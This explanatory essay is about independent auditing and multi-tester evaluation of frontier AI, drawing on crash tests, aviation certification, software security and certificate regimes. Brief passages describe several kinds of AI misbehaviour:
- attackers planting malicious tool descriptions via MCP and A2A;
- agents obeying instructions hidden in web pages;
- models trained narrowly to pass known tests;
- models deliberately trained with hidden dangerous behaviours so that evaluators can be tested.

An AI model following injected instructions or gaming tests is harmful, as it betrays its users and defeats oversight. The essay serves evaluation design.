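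There has been some progress toward independent evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the findings. METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and was free to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The EU's code requires its signatories to get independent outside evaluations unless they can't find qualified evaluators, an exception that could matter a great deal because so few evaluators are available.

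### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how far to trust it. The costs below are the proposal's own estimates and are very uncertain.

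| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, decision records and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and major decisions | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
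| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

PIP might well have passed an audit like level 1, because auditors at that level accept most of what a company tells them without checking it. At level 2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers get, which is the nearest equivalent to cutting open an implant.

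Brundage and colleagues raise many of the objections themselves. Rigid criteria could turn audits into box-ticking, while flexible ones would let companies shop for a favourable opinion. They propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke credentials, modelled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal. If a law required audits before there were enough skilled auditors, some firms would probably produce poor audits. The cost could also put off small companies. And the public may take a level 1 audit as proof that a model is safe, although some other industries wouldn't call such a limited review an audit.

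The proposal is weaker on payment. It lets companies pay their own auditors below level 3, so the audits that are feasible today could still have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, such as payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They call for progress by the end of 2026 but don't recommend a particular option. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or could sell audits, which is a reason to look closely at this part of the proposal.

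Gujarat's results favour combining a central fund with random assignment and rechecks. But random assignment needs a pool of auditors who can do each other's work, and Gujarat had more willing auditors than it needed. Evaluators of frontier AI often specialise. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks, and one of them has advised its developer, a regulator has only two to choose from.

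The most important objection is that auditors have few detailed public standards to apply. Much of their work would be checking whether a company follows its own safety policy. Suppose a regulator assigns the auditor, pays the fee and publishes every result, but the policy lets the company release a model whenever it decides the benefits outweigh the risks. If the company released a dangerous model, the auditor could still truthfully report full compliance, because the company chose the standard.

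## When several independent tests catch more than one

If a developer has to pass every test, adding a second test can't let more dangerous systems through, and it lets fewer through if it catches some that the first one missed. But two tests can look quite different and still miss the same ones.

### Reasons to want several tests

Each test misses different problems. A study with forty volunteers can miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations, while an automated test with thousands of questions can miss a danger that appears only after someone has worked with a model for a week.

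Rival testers may also improve each other's work. If one institute finds a danger that another missed, the second has a reason to change its test. This works best when the testers don't depend on developers for business.

A developer can easily game a single well-known test by training a model on similar tasks until it passes, without making it safer in any other way. Preparing separately for five different tests takes more work, so making the model safer in general may become the easier option.

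If everyone relies on one test, a mistake in it affects every model. With several tests, the others may catch what the faulty one misses.

Much of this depends on the tests failing on different systems, which is the weakest part of the argument.

### From 4 per cent to 12

In the earlier example, two tests each missed 20 per cent of dangerous systems, and requiring systems to pass both let through only 4 per cent because the misses were independent. Suppose instead that the dangerous systems that get past the first test are also harder for the second to catch, so it misses 60 per cent of them. Of 100 dangerous systems, the first test misses 20 and the second misses 12 of those. The second test is still worth having, but three times as many dangerous systems get through as when the misses were independent.

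Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for pairs of AI models that check the same claims, and it works equally well for tests. If the tests miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the dangerous systems, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When two tests each miss 20 per cent, the share that both miss is 4 per cent plus 16 per cent times *ρ*. The 12 per cent in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

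Making the second test better can improve on that as much as making it less like the first. If the correlation between the tests fell to 0.25, 8 per cent of dangerous systems would get through. If the correlation stayed at 0.5 but the second test missed only 10 per cent of dangerous systems instead of 20, the result would also be 8 per cent.

### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Engineers who use this method hope that different programmers will make different mistakes. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates the method to 1978.

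Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

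Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times.

One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from California failed on all of them. Given how often each failed overall, they probably would not have shared even one failure by chance.

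Some of the shared mistakes were simple. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

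The experiment refuted the assumption of independence for this program, but it did not show that extra versions are useless. The published tables imply that the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while the average pair failed together about 13 times. If failures were independent, we would expect less than one joint failure per pair. Assuming independence therefore greatly overstates the benefit of a second program, but the benefit was still large. Knight and Leveson warned against concluding that the method doesn't work, and said their result might not extend to other programs.

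It is also hard to prove that two very reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two programs each failed once in a million hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 114 million years, which is too rarely to test.

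Hardware designers plan for diversity by looking for causes that could make several parts fail together and changing the design to remove them. An institute that adds a second safety test could do the same by first asking what the existing test is likely to miss.

### A crash test the government didn't run

By 2012 most new American cars did well in frontal crash tests. In the government's test, a car hit a rigid barrier across its full width at 35 miles an hour, according to Work Truck. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran a test in which 40 per cent of the car's width hit a barrier that gave way. Nearly every car earned the top rating, "good".

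People were still dying in these cars. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers were small-overlap crashes, in which only the front corner takes the impact. Such a crash can bypass the main structure that absorbs the force.

In 2012 IIHS therefore began crashing cars into a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour so that only 25 per cent of the car's width, on the driver's side, hit it. The new test found weaknesses that the older ones had missed. Claims Journal (2012) reported that only three of the first 11 cars, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, were rated good or acceptable. Four were rated poor, including the Audi A4 and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class.

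Carmakers responded quickly, and they had a commercial reason to. The Volvo S60 was one of two cars rated good, and *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* (Cicchino, 2012) found that about half of the dealers reported more customer enquiries within weeks. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. Almost every vehicle IIHS tests now earns one.

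The better ratings seem to have saved lives. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found that drivers of cars rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. They adjusted for factors including the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Since the comparison covered all frontal crashes, the benefit in small-overlap crashes may be much larger. But cars that do well in a recent test tend to be newer, so some of the 12 per cent may come from other improvements.

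IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its crash tests together saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the share of cars rated good would never have risen without the tests.

The small-overlap test also shows how carmakers design for the test they face. In 2016 IIHS crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger side. All had good driver-side ratings, but only one would have earned a good rating for the passenger side, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The Toyota RAV4's structure was pushed in up to 13 inches further than in the driver-side test, and its door opened. Passengers had less protection than the rating suggested, though this wasn't simply gaming, because IIHS had encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first if that was quicker.

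The RAV4 and another SUV did well on the passenger side in the older 40 per cent test. Countries that drive on the left run that test with the driver on the right, so a company that sells the same car worldwide has to protect both sides. Although foreign testers used much the same method, they closed a gap in the older test by seating the driver on the other side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test.

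The crash tests worked well together partly because car makers couldn't choose between them. A buyer could look up both the government's result and IIHS's. IIHS also gets its money from insurers, who pay when people are hurt, so it has little reason to please a car maker with an easy test. An AI evaluator that depends on developers for early access has more reason to please them.

### Two approvals of the 737 MAX

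Both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had approved the Boeing 737 MAX when it entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A main cause was MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from one sensor.

Two regulators approved the aircraft, but they did not each examine it in full. The FAA was the primary certifier, and EASA concentrated on new or difficult features that others had pointed out to it. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that MCAS "was not adequately highlighted" as either new or critical. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that an agreement in force since 2011 had gradually reduced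 the agency's involvement in projects the FAA approved. A second examiner that relies mainly on the first to decide what to check will tend to miss the same things.

After the crashes, about 20 EASA experts spent around 20 months on the agency's own assessment, according to EASA (2020). They found problems beyond MCAS. Damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots, and the wires had to be separated before the aircraft could fly again. EASA also banned the aircraft from certain high-precision approaches because simulator tests didn't fully support them.

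A second examiner needs time and access as well as independence, so an independent examination in 2017 might not have prevented the crashes. By 2019 the experts knew that something was badly wrong and roughly where to look. EASA had listed the wiring rules among the focus topics of its original review, but the wiring problem came to light only in the later one.

### When everyone shares the same flaw

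Two regulators can disagree about an aircraft, but thousands of products that contain the same software may all have the same flaw, no matter how many companies make them.

In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites used to encrypt connections. An attacker could send a website a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The website returned the message plus whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords or the site's secret key. About half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. The flaw was in OpenSSL's code, not in the encryption standard, so sites that followed the same standard with different software were unaffected.

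The weak cipher in GSM was worse in this respect because it was part of the standard, so even a phone that followed the specification perfectly was vulnerable to eavesdroppers. GSM's designers had kept the cipher secret, so outside experts couldn't check it before it went into use. Researchers worked out the full design in 1999 and soon published practical attacks.

The GSM mobile phone standard had more than one cipher, but they all used the same key. In 2003 Israeli researchers showed that an attacker posing as a base station could make a phone use the weakest cipher, find the key in under a second, and then decrypt calls protected by a stronger one. Having several ciphers gave callers little extra safety because the attacker could choose which one the phone used.

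Rival American phone standards had a similar problem, and researchers broke one of their ciphers in 1997. Both groups of designers had worked in secret, at a time when governments restricted strong encryption. Separate committees can make the same mistake if they work under the same pressures.

Agent protocols could spread a weakness in much the same way. An agent decides which tools to use by reading descriptions of them. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) note in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that attackers can deliver malicious descriptions through protocols such as MCP and A2A. If a popular protocol made it too easy to trust these descriptions, agents from many companies would be exposed at once.

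### Repairing it once

The best reply is that people can fix a shared component once for everyone. OpenSSL's maintainers released a fix on the day Heartbleed became public. Large technology companies afterwards began to fund the library, which a handful of people had maintained with very little money.

Suppose any such library has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, 10 per cent of websites are exposed, whether they all use one library or split equally among five.

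| | One library | Five independent libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of sites exposed | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that some sites are exposed | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that all sites are exposed | 10% | 0.001% |

With five libraries, failures are more frequent but smaller. If one well-funded library could cut its own risk to 3 per cent, sharing it would lead to less damage on average. Five would still be better if a failure everywhere at once would be a disaster, for example because it left no bank's website safe to use.

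A repair also helps only those who install it. Most vulnerable websites installed the OpenSSL fix, but attackers might already have copied their keys, and only about a tenth of the sites replaced their certificates within a month. GSM's cipher was built into handsets and base stations, and many networks still used it more than a decade after the first practical attacks. MCP is closer to OpenSSL, because its maintainers can update the official software kits. But someone who published a small tool and forgot about it may never install the update.

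Correcting a flawed safety test doesn't by itself fix the models that have already passed it. A developer can retest a model it runs on its own computers and withdraw it if necessary, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. The reply is therefore much stronger for protocols and software than for safety tests.

### Do AI tests and judges make the same mistakes?

Many AI safety tests use a second AI model to judge which answers are unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five popular tests of harmful answers, three of which used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. Those three have different questions and scoring rules, but a weakness in GPT-4o-mini could affect them all.

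Judges from different companies are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, which suggests that shared blind spots could get worse as models improve.

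*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Human annotators were more independent, worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets.

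The judges in that study decided questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and people often disagreed about the answers, so the figures may not apply to safety. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations together beat each individual judge despite being worth only 2.6 effective votes.

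Choosing a judge from another model family may not help much either. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, this reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. The share rose slightly with another way of reading the models' internal states. Differences in accuracy also affected the results, as the formula would suggest.

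They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The check can't detect shared errors when both models consistently choose the wrong answer.

AI judges may share some weaknesses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit content such as violence. The judges on a panel might therefore all approve the same bad financial advice.

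Safety tests often disagree. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four tests of agent safety and found no evidence that the tests ranked them in similar orders. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between three such tests across 18 models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that tests of the same safety concept often correlated weakly. In part of the study, whether tests used an AI judge predicted similar results better than whether they measured the same concept.

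The scoring can matter more than the questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used five scorers to grade the same answers to one set of questions. The scorer that came with the questions rated 97 per cent of the answers unsafe, while the one with the strictest standard for evidence of harm rated only 12 per cent unsafe. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank whichever test they took, but the ranks of those in the middle varied a good deal. The comparison is only suggestive because it covered just 13 models, all open-source.

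Disagreement between tests may be a good sign. An agent can refuse every harmful request from its user and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Tests of these two dangers should give different results for such an agent, and a developer should have to pass both.

But a low correlation between two tests' errors is useful only if each test is reasonably accurate. If each test's result were an independent coin toss, the errors would be independent, but requiring a model to pass both tests would let through a quarter of dangerous models and block three-quarters of safe ones.

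Researchers could measure this directly by training some models to have a hidden dangerous behavior, mixing them with ordinary models, and giving them all to two teams that don't know which is which. If the first team missed 20 of 100 altered models, the researchers could count how many of those 20 the second team caught. They could also count how many ordinary models each team wrongly failed. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so the teams could miss more of the accidental ones.

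## Common rules with several testers

Several independent tests catch more problems than one test does, but a developer that sells in twenty countries can hardly go through a full evaluation in each. Governments can reduce the amount of testing by relying on each other's testers. How much safety they give up depends on which parts of the testing they leave to others.

### Three ways to share the work

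Suppose two countries test bicycle helmets by dropping them onto a steel block. Country A drops them from 1.5 metres and country B from 2 metres.

Under mutual recognition, B accepts certificates from A. B could let A's laboratories run B's 2-metre test, which saves manufacturers a second trip and keeps B's pass mark. Or B could accept A's 1.5-metre test instead. A company in B whose helmet failed at 2 metres could then get it certified in A and sell it at home.

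Accreditation is a check on the tester. An accreditation body visits the laboratory in A, examines its equipment and staff, and may send it a helmet whose test result the body already knows. These checks can show that the laboratory measures 1.5 metres accurately, but not that 1.5 metres is high enough.

With a shared minimum, both countries require helmets to survive the 1.5-metre drop, and either may require more. B accepts A's result for that drop and runs only the 2-metre test itself. B never has to accept a helmet that fails its 2-metre test, but manufacturers save less.

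The differences matter most when one tester is careless. A medical device approved by any of Europe's certifiers could be sold in every national market, so a weak check in one country put patients in all of them at risk.

### Computer security certificates

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as routers and smartcards. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes the process from a former evaluator's viewpoint. The manufacturer writes a document stating what the product protects and which parts the evaluation covers. An accredited laboratory sets up the product following the manufacturer's instructions, runs tests and searches for known weaknesses. A national agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) has more than thirty members, and they all recognise the certificate.

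Evaluations traditionally have one of seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, and higher levels involve closer examination. Under the first agreement, from 2000, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains that the 2014 agreement covers evaluations only up to EAL2, unless they follow a "collaborative protection profile". Governments, manufacturers and laboratories write these profiles together, and each profile sets requirements for one type of product. Without such a profile, other members still recognise a product's EAL4 certificate, but only up to EAL2.

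The management committee of the CCRA (2012) wanted comparable results that evaluators elsewhere could reproduce. A shared profile could go above EAL2, up to EAL4, only if its authors showed that evaluators in different countries would get reproducible results. Two countries objected to the EAL2 limit for other products. The committee's concern about reproducibility was reasonable because some of the work depends heavily on who does it. Patel explains that no procedure can specify how to find an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

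Recognition at higher levels continued among a smaller group of countries. A separate European agreement covers smartcards and similar devices. According to BSI, when the agreement took effect it recognised certification bodies for these devices from only Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands. Governments seem more willing to rely on each other's judgement when there are few of them and they all know the product well.

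The evidence that certification reflects a product's security is mixed. In 2006 American government auditors criticised the US programme for offering no evidence that the Common Criteria improved products (FCW, *GAO*, 2006). Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, later matched 5,356 certificates against the main US database of known vulnerabilities and found 362 products with at least one vulnerability. They left smartcards out of the main analysis because the smartcard industry seldom reports flaws through the database.

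Products with higher assurance levels had less severe flaws on average (a correlation of −0.28), but not clearly fewer of them (−0.02). The evaluation may not be the cause, because manufacturers that pay for a demanding one may be more careful anyway. The comparison also can't show whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones.

About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public only after certification, which is not a serious criticism of the evaluators. More worryingly, one manufacturer took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public beforehand.

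High levels didn't prevent the ROCA flaw either, which let attackers work out secret keys made by certain Infineon chips. Other certified products contained these chips, and Janovsky and colleagues found more than a hundred certificates that referred to just two of the certificates for the vulnerable chips. Estonia's identity cards weren't among them, because they used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library. A government that had accepted all these certificates separately would still have relied on the same library.

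A certificate also covers only one version of a product in one configuration. A customer may therefore have to choose between keeping the certified version and installing a patch for a known security flaw. Patel adds that nobody is responsible for monitoring this after the sale.

The methods are also diverging. The United States has dropped the assurance levels and requires products to match a shared profile exactly, while much of the world still uses the levels and the EU now runs its own scheme. Patel considers it an open question whether the methods will converge or split into regional systems.

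### One safety standard and its versions

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, came out in parts between 1998 and 2000. It gives industries a common method they can adapt. Engineers identify a hazard, decide how much a safety system has to reduce the risk, and assign the system a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would become dangerous once every ten years, and the company will accept an accident once in 5,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail no more than once in 500 times the plant needs it. SIL 2 covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000, so the shut-off has to meet that level. Higher levels also require stricter design and checking, since nobody can measure in advance how often a programmer's mistake will cause a failure.

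The version for process plants, IEC 61511, came out in 2003. It suits companies that assemble safety systems from devices they buy, and lets them use a device that has a good enough record in similar conditions. The version for cars, ISO 26262, followed in 2011, and machinery and nuclear plants also have versions.

The car version had to allow for the driver, who can sometimes prevent an accident when the electronics fail. It gives each hazard a level from ASIL A to ASIL D, based on how severe the harm would be, how often the driving situation occurs and how easily people could avoid the harm. A fault that could kill someone in everyday driving gets a D if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, but a B if at least 99 per cent could.

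Each industry gained rules that fit its own hazards, and engineers kept a common way of working, so a chip maker can reuse much of its analysis. But the safety levels are no longer equivalent. ASIL D's target of less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours would, on its own, match SIL 4. Engineers usually compare ASIL D with SIL 3 instead. A company that sells the same part to refineries and car makers may need two assessments.

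A general AI evaluation standard with separate versions for hacking and biology could have the same problem. Specialists could choose suitable tests for each field, but a "High" rating for hacking might mean much more or less danger than the same rating for biology.

### Web certificates

A browser treats a website as genuine if an issuer the browser trusts has signed the site's certificate. Any trusted issuer can vouch for almost any website, so one careless issuer puts almost every website at risk. Browser makers and issuers therefore agree on minimum rules, called the Baseline Requirements, through a group called the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover how issuers check that an applicant controls a website, how long certificates last and how quickly issuers must cancel faulty ones. Outside auditors check the issuers every year.

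Each major browser maker still decides for itself which issuers to trust. In 2024 the issuer Entrust found that it had issued more than 26,000 certificates without a required piece of information, and it was slow to cancel them because its customers would have had to replace them at short notice. That June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later in the year, citing a pattern of failures over several years. Apple and Mozilla followed with their own cut-off dates. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so websites had time to move to another issuer.

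Google acted first, but the other companies could judge Entrust's record for themselves. Issuers report their mistakes in a public database, and people had been discussing that record on Mozilla's public forum for weeks.

A browser maker can also raise the minimum standard. In 2019 the forum voted on a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about thirteen months. The browser makers supported it, but it failed because too many issuers opposed it. Apple then announced that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the forum added it to the shared rules in 2020.

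A website needs a certificate that works in every popular browser, so issuers have to satisfy the strictest browser's rules. This is like having to pass both tests in the earlier example of two imperfect tests, whereas recognising another country's weaker test is like letting the developer choose which one to pass. But a company with a very popular browser can impose a bad rule as easily as a good one.

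### American and European cars

In August 2025 the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) had examined whether cars built to the two sets of rules protect people equally well.

They used records of crashes in which someone was hurt and at least one vehicle needed towing. From these they built one statistical model of injury risk in cars built to US rules and another for cars built to EU rules. American and European crashes differ, so comparing injury rates directly would have mixed the effect of the cars with that of the roads. The models for front and side crashes accounted for the crash's severity and direction, the person's age and seat belt use. The researchers then applied both models to the same crashes, first a set from the United States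 and then one from Europe.

The table gives the average estimated risk of serious or fatal injury to people in the front seats, taken from the 2018 journal version, *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*. The last column gives the probability that the true difference is no more than two percentage points in either direction.

| Crashes | US-rule cars | EU-rule cars | Probability of a small difference |
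|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, in the US | 3.5% | 2.3% | 59% |
| Front and side, in the EU | 6.5% | 5.2% | 39% |
| Rollover, in the US | 7.1% | 12.8% | 17% |
| Rollover, in the EU | 6.7% | 10.3% | 25% |

European cars probably protect people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers. The estimates are imprecise, and the range of plausible differences includes zero in all four rows. Flannagan and colleagues reported the probability of a small difference because failing to find a clear difference isn't evidence that two things are equal. They chose the two-point margin only as an illustration, and said negotiators should decide how large a difference to tolerate.

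Whether European or American cars are safer overall depends on where people drive them. Based on figures for American crashes, European cars are safer if rollovers make up less than about 17 per cent of crashes, and American cars are safer above that share. Two regimes could therefore look equivalent on average but leave people exposed to different dangers.

The rules may not have caused these differences. Consumer crash ratings also differ between the two regions, and buyers in one may choose safer models. The Alliance of Automotive Manufacturers paid for the research, although the results gave little support for treating the two regimes as equal.

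The 2015 report also found that European driver-side mirrors do more to prevent lane-change crashes, while American headlamps make pedestrians easier to see. But the injury comparison left out pedestrians and cyclists for lack of data. The *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* from ETSC, a European road safety group, says that the United States has no pedestrian protection requirements and cites an industry-commissioned study as finding European cars 33 per cent safer in front and side crashes. The table shows about the same figure for American crashes, but 20 per cent for European ones.

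These results don't support treating the two regimes as equivalent in every area. A regulator could, for instance, accept foreign tests for front and side crashes but still require its own for rollovers and pedestrian impacts.

### When one country could accept another's AI evaluation

Suppose Britain tests whether a model can help with hacking, and Japan wants to rely on the result. An honest British report could mislead Japan in five ways, and each suggests a condition for accepting the report.

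The model on sale in Japan may not be the one Britain tested, so the test report should identify the exact version, including the tools and safeguards around it. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights would reveal any change to them, but customers can't check the fingerprint of a model that runs on the developer's computers.

The British testers may also not have tried hard enough, so the report should state how many attempts, which tools and how many hours of expert work went into drawing out the model's abilities. A similar problem led the CCRA to cut recognition to EAL2, and it may be worse for AI. Patel points out that Common Criteria evaluators can work through a list of claims, such as the encryption methods a router supports, but a learned model's behaviour can't be listed this way.

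Third, the testers may not have seen enough, as happened in Europe's first review of the 737 MAX. They need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and perhaps its written reasoning and the developer's own results. The report should list what the developer withheld.

Even with full access, the testers may lack skill. An accreditation body could check their skill by giving them models with planted dangerous behaviours, much as it might send a laboratory a helmet whose test result it already knows.

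Finally, the result may be out of date, even if the model's weights never change, because people can find better ways to use the model. The result should expire on a fixed date, as a web certificate does, or sooner if the developer changes the model or someone finds a much better way to draw out its abilities.

Existing institutions meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | What exists | What is missing |
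|---|---|---|
| Same version | System cards name the model, and some list later changes | A way for foreign authorities to check which model is running |
| Stated effort | The international network's guidance covers elicitation | A required minimum effort, and a duty to report it |
| Adequate access | British and American institutes have agreements with leading developers | A right to access, and a standard statement of what testers couldn't see |
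| Competent tester | General accreditation of laboratories, and AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest | An agreed test of skill at finding dangerous abilities |
| Expiry date | Developers retest some models when they update them | A common date or event after which a result lapses |

The second condition is probably the easiest to meet, because testers already know what they did and only have to write it down. The third is harder, since a developer that gives Britain access voluntarily can withdraw it.

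If the report met all five conditions, Japan could accept the British measurement without accepting Britain's decision about the model. It could apply a stricter threshold to the same score and run only the tests Britain had left out, such as attacks written in Japanese. As with the cars, Japan should decide separately for each danger whether to accept another country's results, because a country with excellent hacking tests may have poor biological tests.

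Japan would also need to be able to stop trusting a tester, as browser makers can with certificate issuers, and to publish its reasons so that other countries could judge them. This would protect people less than it does on the web. A browser maker can reject an issuer's new certificates with a software update, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. For models with downloadable weights, Japan would therefore have to check the tester before release.
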